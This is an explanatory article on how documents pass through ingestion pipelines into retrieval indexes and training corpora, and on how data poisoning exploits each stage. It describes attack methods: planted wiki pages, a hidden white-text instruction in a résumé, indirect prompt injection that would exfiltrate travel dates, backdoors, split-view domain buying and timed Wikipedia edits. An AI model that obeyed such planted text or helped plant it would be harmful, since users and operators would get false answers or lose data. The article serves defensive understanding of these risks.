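# Data Ingestion Pipelines and Data Poisoning: Retrieval Indexes and Training Corpora

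## How documents become a searchable index or a training corpus

A data ingestion pipeline is software that fetches data from its sources, converts it into a usable form and loads it into a store. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on two such stores. Developers train a model on a training corpus, a very large collection of text. Once the model is in use, other software can search a retrieval index, a store of short passages, and give the model those relevant to a user's question. Data poisoning means planting material in either store so that the AI system later behaves as the attacker wants. How easily this works depends on how each stage of the pipeline processes an ordinary document.

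The basic design is older than language models. Database engineers have long moved records between systems in three steps: extract, transform and load (ETL). A retailer's pipeline might extract the day's sales from every shop's tills, transform them (one currency, one date format, no duplicate receipts) and load the result into a central database. In a variant called ELT, engineers load the raw data first, usually into a cheap bulk store known as a data lake, and transform it when somebody needs it. This makes loading faster, and because the originals remain in the store, engineers can rerun the transformation after improving it. The drawback is that the store fills up with data nobody has checked.

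Retrieval indexes mostly follow the ETL order, while training corpora tend to follow ELT. For example, the non-profit Common Crawl publishes raw copies of billions of web pages, and each model developer downloads them and cleans them in its own way.

### From a wiki page to an index

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question by searching an index and giving the passages found to a language model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, described it as a combination of two memories. One was the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the other was an index of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. They showed that replacing the index updates the information the system can draw on without changing the model. That is still the main attraction for companies, because their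 documents change weekly, more often than their models do.

Suppose a company's internal wiki has a travel policy page, and one sentence on it limits hotels to 150 dollars a night. When an employee asks the company's AI assistant what she may spend on a hotel, the assistant should answer from that page. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of such a system into an ingestion phase, which runs when a document arrives, and a serving phase, which runs when somebody asks a question, possibly months later.

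Ingestion begins with a connector, which pulls data out of a source. Microsoft offers one that copies pages from Confluence, a widely used wiki product, into the index behind its Copilot assistant. An administrator gives the connector a service account (a login for software) with read access to the wiki. By default, the connector takes every page and blog post, and it starts as soon as the administrator creates the connection. Administrators can narrow the selection, for instance to pages edited in the last two years, but nobody has to approve individual pages.

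The connector retrieves web markup or an attached file, and an extractor turns it into plain text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) breaks the extraction of office documents into three choices: which parts of the file to read, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and how to order text that is laid out in two dimensions. If the travel policy gives its limits in a table, the extractor has to flatten the table into lines, and a poor extractor will leave "hotel" and "150" far apart. A developer could avoid this problem by rendering each page as an image for a model that reads images. According to Li, text extraction is roughly two orders of magnitude cheaper, which explains why most pipelines use it.

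Cleaning then strips what is not content, such as menus, footers and empty sections. After that the pipeline cuts the text into chunks, short passages that it will store as separate entries. Chunk sizes are usually in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. The simplest method slides a window along the document. Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, write it as

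C_i = T[(i − 1)S : (i − 1)S + W]

where T is the list of tokens, W the window size and S the stride, the distance from the start of one chunk to the start of the next. Suppose the travel policy runs to 1,200 tokens, with a window of 300 and an overlap of 50. The stride is then 250, and the chunks cover tokens 1–300, 251–550, 501–800, 751–1,050 and 1,001–1,200. That makes five chunks, the last of them short.

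The overlap protects sentences at the edges of chunks. If the hotel sentence occupies tokens 590 to 612, four chunks without overlap would have a boundary at token 600, which might leave the word "hotel" in one chunk and the figure in another. With the overlap, the third chunk contains the whole sentence. Any other sentence of up to 50 tokens will also appear whole in at least one chunk, wherever it falls.

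*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) compared chunk overlaps of 0 and 20 per cent on questions about Wikipedia and found no measurable benefit from overlap. The system tested searched by weighted words and had no reranker, so the finding may not carry over to other designs. Overlap also increases storage. An overlap ratio r multiplies the number of chunks by 1/(1 − r), so 20 per cent overlap means storing 25 per cent more chunks. OpenAI's search service for developers nevertheless defaults to 800-token chunks with 400 tokens of overlap, according to the company's guide *Retrieval*. This roughly doubles the index and puts nearly every sentence into two chunks. *How content chunking works for knowledge bases*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a default of about 300 tokens per chunk that keeps sentences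 whole.

Where a document is split affects what a search can find. Shaukat and colleagues tested 36 chunking methods with five embedding models on six subjects and scored the top five results on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups of neighbouring paragraphs did best, at about 0.46, while fixed-length character chunks stayed below 0.25. The fixed-length method was a weak baseline because it split the text every 100 characters, which is shorter than many sentences. It is still plausible that grouping paragraphs works better, and Bennani and Moslonka also found that splitting at sentence ends beat splitting at a fixed token count. Other systems embed the whole document before splitting it, an approach called late chunking.

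Some cleaning happens after documents are split into chunks. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that discards chunks below a 20-token threshold and then checks, before any search, whether the correct answer is still in the remaining chunks. This pipeline would discard a chunk containing only the line "Hotels: 150 dollars a night".

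Each surviving chunk gets metadata. Microsoft's connector copies the page's title, authors, last editor, creation and modification dates, web address, and number of likes. These fields provide basic provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, who wrote it and when. AWS also keeps a mapping from every chunk back to its original document, an early form of what engineers call lineage. Microsoft's connector carries over permissions too. The service account can read everything in its scope, but the employee asking the question may not be allowed to, so the connector matches wiki users to company accounts. By default, a search returns only pages that the employee could open in the wiki itself, but an administrator can choose to show the indexed pages to everyone.

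An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The models in the Shaukat comparison produced between 64 and 1,024 numbers per chunk. Questions must later go through the same model, or one trained alongside it, because embeddings from unrelated models are not comparable. The pipeline then loads each chunk's embedding, text and metadata into the index, which makes the travel policy searchable.

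The index then has to stay current. Microsoft's connector runs an incremental crawl every 15 minutes, which picks up new and edited pages, and a full crawl every 24 hours. If the finance team edits the hotel limit, the assistant should have the new figure within about 15 minutes. If the team deletes the page, the old figure can stay in the index for up to a day, because incremental crawls do not detect deletions. Microsoft's *Copilot connectors SDK best practices* explains that a full crawl removes anything in the index that is no longer at the source. Developers who write their own connectors can send deletions sooner.

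Permission changes also used to wait for the daily crawl. Microsoft has since launched a more frequent sync, according to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025, last updated October 2026). OpenAI warns developers that search results may include text from a file for a short period even after they remove it.

### From a question to a passage

In the serving phase, the retriever scores the stored chunks against the employee's question. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings q and c:

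cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so dividing by it leaves a score that depends only on their directions. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. In a simplified example with three numbers per vector instead of several hundred, the question is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the chunk with the hotel limit is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a chunk about filing receipts is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1 in each comparison. The hotel chunk scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the receipts chunk scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The score measures how close the texts are in subject and wording, not whether 150 dollars is the correct limit.

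Computing that score for every chunk is fast enough for one wiki but slow for a large collection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages and 768 numbers per embedding, one exact search takes about 16 billion multiplications. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search. Lewis and colleagues used Hierarchical Navigable Small World, which links each embedding to some of its neighbours in a layered graph. A search starts in a sparse top layer and moves in long jumps towards the question's embedding, then drops to denser layers and takes shorter steps until no neighbour is closer. It visits a tiny fraction of the index, and the time needed grows more slowly than the index does, but it occasionally misses a chunk that an exact search would have found.

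Keyword scoring is older, and many systems run it alongside embeddings. Its standard formula is BM25, which adds up a contribution from each word t of the question:

IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, and IDF(t) is a weight that is higher for words that are rarer across the index, so "hotel" counts for more than "the". The constant b penalises long chunks, and k₁ controls how quickly the effect of repetition levels off. Hu and colleagues give k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75 as the common settings. With these settings, in a chunk of average length, one occurrence of "hotel" contributes 1.0 times the weight, two contribute 1.43 times and ten contribute 2.17 times, and the contribution never exceeds 2.5 times the weight.

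Keyword and embedding scores fail on different kinds of query. OpenAI gives the example of a question about when people went to the moon, and compares a sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 with one about eating a moon cake. A simple word-overlap measure, cruder than BM25, scores the landing sentence 0 per cent and the cake sentence 40 per cent. Cosine similarity between embeddings scores them 65 and 28 per cent. Embeddings are weaker on product codes and unusual names, where the user wants an exact match. OpenAI's service can combine both rankings with adjustable weights.

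The retriever passes on only the k best-scoring chunks, which is called top-k retrieval. Lewis and colleagues retrieved 5 or 10 passages per question in training, and OpenAI's search returns at most 10 by default and 50 on request. A larger k makes it more likely that the right chunk is included, but it also adds irrelevant text. Bennani and Moslonka set a token limit instead of a fixed k. They found that answer quality held steady between 500 and 2,500 tokens, or up to about eight chunks of 300 tokens each, and fell by 4 to 5 per cent at 10,000. The model declined to answer about 30 per cent of questions at 500 tokens and about 11 per cent at 10,000.

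Many systems then add a reranker, a second, slower model that rescores the retrieved chunks and may discard some. The retriever works from embeddings that the pipeline computed before anyone asked a question. A reranker is usually a cross-encoder, which processes the question and one chunk together and can compare them word by word. It must run again for every pair, so it handles only a shortlist. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, observe that rerankers favor coherent passages that directly contain an answer, so a chunk that repeatedly mentions hotels can rank below one that states the limit. But *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports little measurable effect from reranking, and reasonably attributes this to its reranker using nearly the same signal as its retriever.

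Finally, the software puts the remaining chunks and the question into one prompt, and the model answers "150 dollars a night", ideally with a link to the wiki page.

### From the open web to a training corpus

No public crawler can reach the company's wiki. But if the company also posts its travel policy on its website, the page can enter a pipeline that builds a training corpus. Few developers of large models describe these pipelines in detail. The Allen Institute for AI does, for its open model Olmo 3 and the corpus behind it, Dolma 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives document counts for almost every step. Other researchers still train on Dolma 3; *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of an experimental family of language models, used it in November 2026.

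The web part starts from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which hold 252.6 billion documents. An extractor reduces each page to plain text. Rule-based filters then remove pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repeated text, or contain common spam phrases. A small classifier identifies each page's language, and the pipeline keeps only English pages. These steps cut the collection by 84.6 per cent, to 38.8 billion documents.

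Most of what remains is copies, since crawlers revisit the same sites and sites copy one another. The Olmo team deduplicated in three passes:

- Exact matching computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. It left 12.8 billion.
- Near-duplicate matching uses MinHash, a technique whose fingerprints tend to agree when two documents share most of their word sequences. From each cluster of near-copies the team kept the most recently crawled version. It left 9.8 billion.
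- Substring matching looks inside documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that recur elsewhere, such as standard page footers, and keeps at least one occurrence of each. It removed 14 per cent of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

About one in 26 crawled documents gets this far. The travel policy might be one of them if its text is long enough and no other site has a newer copy.

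Quality filtering comes after deduplication in Dolma 3. One classifier sorts documents into 24 topics, and another gives each a quality score. The team trained the quality classifier on good examples, mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an online forum, and on bad examples sampled from ordinary web text. A high score therefore means a page resembles helpful explanatory writing. None of these steps checks facts, so a travel policy with the wrong hotel limit would score the same as one with the right limit.

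Mixing determines how much of each topic and source goes into training. The team trained many small models on different mixtures, scored each on a set of tests, fitted a statistical model to the results and chose the mixture with the best predicted score. Within each topic, it repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and removed the lowest-scoring ones. The final mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 per cent come from Common Crawl pages and 13.6 per cent from scientific PDFs that the institute gathered with its own crawler. The rest is code, mathematics and Wikipedia, with Wikipedia at 0.04 per cent.

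Two groups can train on slightly different text from the same named corpus because published recipes leave some room for interpretation. The files for Dolma 3's web text mark repeated passages for removal, for example, but *SwaFlow* found no instructions for applying the marks and left the passages in. This affected 14.3 per cent of documents but only 1.63 per cent of the text.

Training runs the mix through the model once, in small batches, and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the text better. The weights contain no separate entry for the travel policy. If the model learns the hotel limit at all, that information is spread across billions of weights that every other document has also changed.

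### Where the routes differ

Unlike a synced index, a training corpus goes out of date. Dolma 3's web pages stop at the end of 2024 and its Wikipedia text at March 2023, so a model trained on it in late 2026 learned from an encyclopedia more than three years old. A corpus is also harder to inspect. Colleagues who read the company's wiki can spot a wrong limit, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes training datasets as too large for people to scrutinise. It adds that undoing the harm from bad training data may require retraining the model from scratch. People do have a role in filtering. Human annotators helped work out which kinds of PDF were too private to include in Dolma 3, and language models then applied the rules to the collection.

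| | Retrieval index | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | A connector logs in to chosen sources | A crawler collects public pages |
| Text extraction | Software turns pages and files into plain text | The same |
| Selection | Light; the default is often to take everything | Heavy; about 96 per cent of crawled web documents drop out in Dolma 3 |
| What the store holds | Chunks with embeddings, metadata and permissions | Documents with topic labels and quality scores |
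| How the model uses it | Receives a few chunks with each question | Learns from the whole mix during training |
| Update speed | Minutes for edits, up to a day for deletions | Months or years; new text needs a new training run |
| Who inspects the data | Authors and readers at the source; often nobody between source and index | Automatic filters, with people setting the rules |
| Deletion later | Yes, once a crawl or an operator removes the chunks | Easy in the corpus files; a trained model may need retraining |

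## What counts as poisoning, and why ingestion is said to be its entry point

Suppose an employee wants a better hotel than the travel limit of 150 dollars a night allows. She poisons the index by creating a page on the company wiki called "Updated travel limits" that gives the figure as 400 dollars. The connector copies the page within 15 minutes, nobody reviews it, and the assistant starts telling her colleagues that they may spend 400 dollars.

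More formally, let D be the corpus that a pipeline would have collected without interference. An attacker adds a set of items P, and may also overwrite a set R of existing items. The pipeline then loads

D′ = (D \ R) ∪ P

which means D without R, plus P. In the wiki example P is one page and R is empty. Poisoning is the deliberate choice of P and R so that a system built on D′ behaves as the attacker wants. It succeeds if that system does so and a system built on D would not have. The second half of that test is easy to forget when reading an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system gives the result the attacker wanted. If a system gives the wanted answer in 10 cases out of 100 without any poison and in 60 with it, the poison accounts for only 50.

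Hu and colleagues study three aims an attacker might have: producing a particular wrong answer, slanting the answer to a question that has no standard one, and producing any invented answer that keeps the right one from appearing. An attacker can slant an answer without writing anything false, so poisoning cannot be defined by falsity. In their main scenario, the attacker cannot inspect or query the target system and can only prepare documents for it to ingest.

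Poisoning is called index poisoning when D′ is a retrieval index and training-data poisoning when D′ is a training corpus. One public web page can do both, but only training-data poisoning changes the model itself. It can leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that poisoned data can also enter through later rounds of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Developers may gather the data for these rounds from large numbers of people.

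### What poisoning is not

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read, so that it follows them instead of its user. A sentence ordering the assistant to send the reader's travel dates to an outside address exploits a different weakness from a false claim such as "The hotel limit is 400 dollars". Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the user's text as data, but language models have no equivalent, as HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, points out. A filter that looks for commands will let the false hotel limit through, because that claim reads like any other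 line of policy.

Search-ranking manipulation moves a page up a list of results, for instance by buying links to it, and doesn't have to change the page's text. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from a security vendor, distinguishes data poisoning from "SEO poisoning", in which criminals manipulate rankings to spread malware. Ranking manipulation can also aid data poisoning when an AI system answers from a web search, because a higher rank makes planted text more likely to reach the model.

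Authorities disagree about whether honest errors count as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software security risks, uses the word more broadly. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* allows for unintentional poisoning, and the 2026 definition, which Vectra AI quotes, covers an "adversary (or unsafe process)". The broad usage suits an operator who has to clean up an index, because the work is much the same whoever wrote the bad page. It is a poor basis for judging the danger from attackers, because any count would mix sabotage with accidents.

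Breaking into the pipeline's own software is different from poisoning its data. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that a malicious dataset had used two flaws in its dataset-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The attack came in through ingestion but did not depend on a model learning or retrieving anything, so Vectra AI's guide separates it from training-data poisoning. The guide does, however, use the term "artifact poisoning" for a model package that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in spring 2026 and installed a program that steals passwords. That package was ordinary malware distributed as an AI model, and statistics that include such packages are of little use for measuring data poisoning.

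### Borderline cases

OWASP describes a job applicant whose PDF résumé contains an instruction to recommend him, written in white text on a white background. The employer's RAG system indexes the file, and when a recruiter later asks about his qualifications, the model follows the instruction. OWASP classifies this as data poisoning, but it is also indirect prompt injection. Both labels fit because "data poisoning" describes where the attacker put the text and "indirect prompt injection" describes how the attack works.

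According to Vectra AI, the effect of an injection typically ends with the session, while poison persists. That distinction doesn't hold for the résumé, because an injection stored in a RAG corpus affects every later interaction that reads from it, as another vendor's guide, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), notes. If an assistant opened the same résumé once and never stored it, that would be injection alone.

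**Marketing text written for AI search.** A hotel chain that rewrites its website so that AI search engines will quote it is also adding text to a corpus to get a particular answer. If the new text truthfully says, in short quotable sentences, that breakfast is free, it is hard to call the chain an attacker, because the search company wants clear pages about hotels and its users get a correct answer. It is easier to call the chain an attacker if it invents fifty travel blogs that all recommend its rooms, because the plan works only if the search company or its users are wrong about who wrote them. Deception about facts or authorship is a reasonable test for poisoning, though it will not settle every case. A "ten best hotels" page on which the chain ranks itself first may contain no false statement and carry the chain's own name, yet mislead people once an assistant repeats the ranking without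 saying who compiled it.

If the wiki still has an outdated policy page from 2023 with a limit of 120 dollars, the assistant may quote it and misinform employees as badly as if someone had planted the page. This is an error rather than poisoning because nobody intended it. But if an employee deliberately restores the same page because its limit was higher, that is poisoning, even though the page was once accurate.

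Some authors want to spoil their work for companies that scrape it without permission. Nightshade, a tool for artists, alters images so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. According to Vectra AI, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to control what the image generator Stable Diffusion SDXL produced for a given prompt. Related tools are meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style, but a 2024 preprint found that ordinary image-enlarging software weakens their protection. Those tools work differently from Nightshade, so the finding does not show that Nightshade fails.

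In 2026, campaigns encouraged authors to poison their own pages to deter scraping. Hu and colleagues propose using their own poison generator for a similar purpose. A site owner would add its output to her pages, where it would disrupt any RAG system that scraped them without permission but leave human visitors' experience unchanged.

Mechanically this is poisoning, since the owner adds P to somebody else's D to make the resulting system misbehave. She has more justification than most attackers because she has every right to edit her own pages. But the scraping system's users, who took nothing from her, get the wrong answers. Unless she can serve the altered text selectively, it will also reach crawlers she is happy to admit. The pipeline operator faces the same filtering problem whatever her motives.

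### How OWASP and NIST divide the same ground

In August 2026 OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its ranked list of risks to applications built on language models. Three of the ten entries concern ingestion. HackerDNA summarises them as follows:

- LLM01, Prompt Injection, covers input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input can arrive in a poisoned wiki page.
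- LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning, covers corrupted data or model files that build the harmful behaviour in beforehand. The corruption can happen at any point from the first round of training to retrieval.
- LLM09, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, covers attacks on similarity search. Many of these work even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious.

These entries overlap. The fake travel page corrupts retrieval data, which puts it under LLM05. But SC Media, in a summary produced with OWASP, lists the poisoning of retrieval results under LLM09. If the page contains a hidden command, LLM01 applies as well.

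The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks first by what the attacker wants to damage (availability, integrity or privacy, with misuse as a fourth category) and then by what the attacker can control. Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to insert or modify training samples "training data control", which enables data poisoning. They call the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will read at runtime "resource control", which enables indirect prompt injection. Because the scheme sorts by access, a false claim in a wiki page falls under the same capability as a hidden command.

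| Case | OWASP 2026 entry | Capability in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| False limit on a wiki page | LLM05 or LLM09 | Resource control |
| Hidden instruction in an indexed résumé | LLM01, LLM05 or LLM09 | Resource control |
| Planted text in a training corpus | LLM05 | Training data control |
| Outdated policy, no attacker | Arguably LLM05, as an "unsafe process" | Out of scope |
| Dataset that runs code on the pipeline's machines | LLM04, Supply Chain | Conventional software risk |

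According to Invicti, the 2026 list's appendix maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including two NIST documents but not the attack taxonomy. One of the nine, MITRE ATLAS, is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that separates the two kinds of poisoning more clearly. Vectra AI reports that the July 2026 version of ATLAS has one entry for training-data poisoning, rated "realized", and another for RAG poisoning, rated only "demonstrated".

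The OWASP ranks are weak evidence of how often any of this happens. Three quarters of the score came from practitioners' votes and one quarter from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", meaning that organisations that block an attack do not generate an incident. That may be right, but an attack that people seldom attempt would also produce few incidents. Vulnerability databases also catalogue flaws in software, so they are unlikely to include a planted document that a working system retrieves as designed. Vectra AI looked in several large industry surveys for a figure on how common data poisoning is and found none.

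### The argument in five premises

Poison enters at ingestion almost by definition, since planted text joins a corpus only when something loads it. The main exception is an intruder who writes directly to the store. Vectra AI emphasises that route, which requires stolen credentials, an account with excessive permissions or a dishonest insider. But an attacker can do without all of these, because the pipeline already has permission to write to the index and will load whatever it finds at the source. The job applicant, for example, submits a résumé at the employer's request and never logs in to the index.

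Real cases of this kind are older than RAG. Vassilev and colleagues describe three:

- In 2016 users of Twitter corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day.
- At about the same time, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to retrain its spam filter in their favour.
- Somebody submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family.

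The taxonomy calls poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process. These three systems were designed to keep updating on whatever people sent them, which gave outsiders some of that control. A retrieval index that syncs every 15 minutes is similar in that it also keeps updating on what it receives, although none of the three incidents involved one.

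For a planted document to change an answer, five things must be true:

1. **Write access.** Someone hostile can write to a source that the pipeline reads.
2. **Survival.** The text gets through extraction, filtering and chunking in a form that still works.
3. **Selection.** The retriever returns it for the relevant question, or the model learns from it in training.
4. **Influence.** It changes the output.
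5. **Failure to catch or remove.** Nobody finds it and takes it out in time.

Call these A₁ to A₅. The probability that an attack succeeds is

Pr(A₁) × Pr(A₂ | A₁) × Pr(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × Pr(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃) × Pr(A₅ | A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄)

where the bar means "given that". With invented values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the product is about 0.15. None of the five steps is less likely than a coin toss, yet the attack fails about six times in seven. The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so one weak link protects the whole system. If better filtering cut survival from 0.8 to 0.05 and nothing else changed, the result would fall below 0.01.

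The conditions matter because the steps affect one another. An attacker can improve selection by packing a passage with words from the expected question, but this may also make the passage look odd and less likely to survive a filter. Multiplying rates from unrelated experiments ignores such trade-offs. Researchers who put the poison into the index themselves also take write access and survival for granted when they measure success. Hu and colleagues likewise criticize earlier attack studies for assuming that the index stores planted text exactly as the attacker wrote it.

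An attacker can also try more than once. If ten planted pages each had an independent 0.15 chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80. But their chances are not independent if all ten need the same login. Suppose the attacker has a 0.5 chance of gaining edit access to the wiki, and each page then has a 0.30 chance of passing the other four steps. The probability of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.70¹⁰), or about 0.49, and no number of extra pages can raise it above 0.5. Planting more pages therefore makes a filter that catches each page by chance less effective, but it doesn't help an attacker who cannot edit the wiki.

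## Who can write to the sources a pipeline reads

An attacker needs a way to get text into at least one source that the pipeline reads. If the pipeline reads sources s₁ to sₙ, and W(s) is the set of people who can put text into source s, then the people who can put text into the index are

W(s₁) ∪ W(s₂) ∪ … ∪ W(sₙ)

where ∪ combines the sets. Adding a source can enlarge this group but never shrink it. A company that lets only its finance team edit the travel policy gains little if its assistant also searches the inbox to which hotels send their offers.

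| Source | Who can write to it | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Anyone, on their own site or in a comment field on someone else's | Search ranking or corpus filters |
| Public wikis | Anyone, until an editor reverts the change | Volunteer editors |
| Support tickets | Any customer | Little, since the company wants to hear complaints |
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows an address | Spam and malware filters |
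| Uploads | Job applicants, customers, suppliers | File-type and virus checks |
| Shared drives, internal wikis | Employees, contractors, anyone with a stolen password | A login, and a name on each edit |
| Purchased or downloaded datasets | The supplier and everyone it collected from | Contracts and spot checks |
| An agent's stored memory | The agent, and indirectly the authors of whatever it reads | The model's own judgement |

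### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Anyone can publish a web page, but the page can poison a training corpus only if a developer collects it. Early poisoning researchers mostly assumed that this would happen. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an attacker to get chosen material into a real dataset without guessing which pages the developer would collect.

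One attack exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content itself. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million captions with the web addresses of their images. The maintainers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from the original addresses, perhaps years later. By then some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anybody can buy those names and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content.

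In each of the ten datasets studied, an attacker could buy enough domains to control at least 0.01 per cent of the images for under 60 dollars a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. With 1,000 dollars, an attacker could control from 0.01 or 0.02 per cent of the images to more than 0.6 per cent, depending on the dataset, and older datasets were generally more exposed. Even in COYO-700M, a new dataset, 0.1 per cent of the images could be controlled within that budget on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

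To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, and answered each request with an error message. They also simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, made a newly trained image model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. The team searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found no malicious case.

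The other route, frontrunning, exploits Wikipedia's publishing schedule. Developers who want its text use complete copies, which the English edition starts producing on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes, but a copy preserves whatever an article said when the copying software reached it. The software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article reached six hours into the last run will be copied about six hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within half an hour.

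A malicious edit misses the Wikipedia snapshot if it is made after the software has copied the article, or so early that an editor reverts it first. The team estimated that an attacker who timed edits to best balance these two risks could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles. For the other languages studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest figure was 25.3 per cent. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they doubt that anyone could reach such totals, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. But an attacker targeting a single article needs far fewer edits and can try again at the next snapshot.

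A few bad Wikipedia articles would be a tiny part of a corpus like Dolma 3, which contains little Wikipedia text. They would matter more in a retrieval index built from Wikipedia, where one article may supply the whole answer.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. The hash changes if the file changes at all, and the downloading software discards any file that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets have adopted hashes. The team also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. However, the check discards a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons such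 as resizing. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests copying articles into each snapshot in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the whole run. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the run lasts 24 hours, this protects about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90 per cent, of the articles. The paper also suggests holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release, which it estimates would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper's 2024 revision doesn't report a change to the schedule. Neither fix works for Common Crawl, because it has no editors and no clean original to compare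 against.

### Campaigns on the open web

People who run their own websites can publish text for crawlers to collect without buying a domain or timing an edit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied three tools that opponents of AI have deployed against crawlers. Two were tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, serves plausible text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found that Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and that one tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a public training dataset. Those 564 documents are a minute share of a crawl that runs to billions. Tarpits are also mainly meant to waste a crawler's time, so much of that text may not be an attempt to affect what a model learns.

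The Pravda network is far bigger, with about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Both reports rely on NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The Decoder notes that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so the operators were plausibly writing for machines.

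NewsGuard put 15 false stories from the network to ten chatbots and concluded that the network had influenced their answers through their training data. The test can't establish this, because many chatbots search the web before answering and can repeat a false story from a page they just found, even if the story wasn't in their training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found chatbots citing the network's sites, which suggests retrieval more than training.

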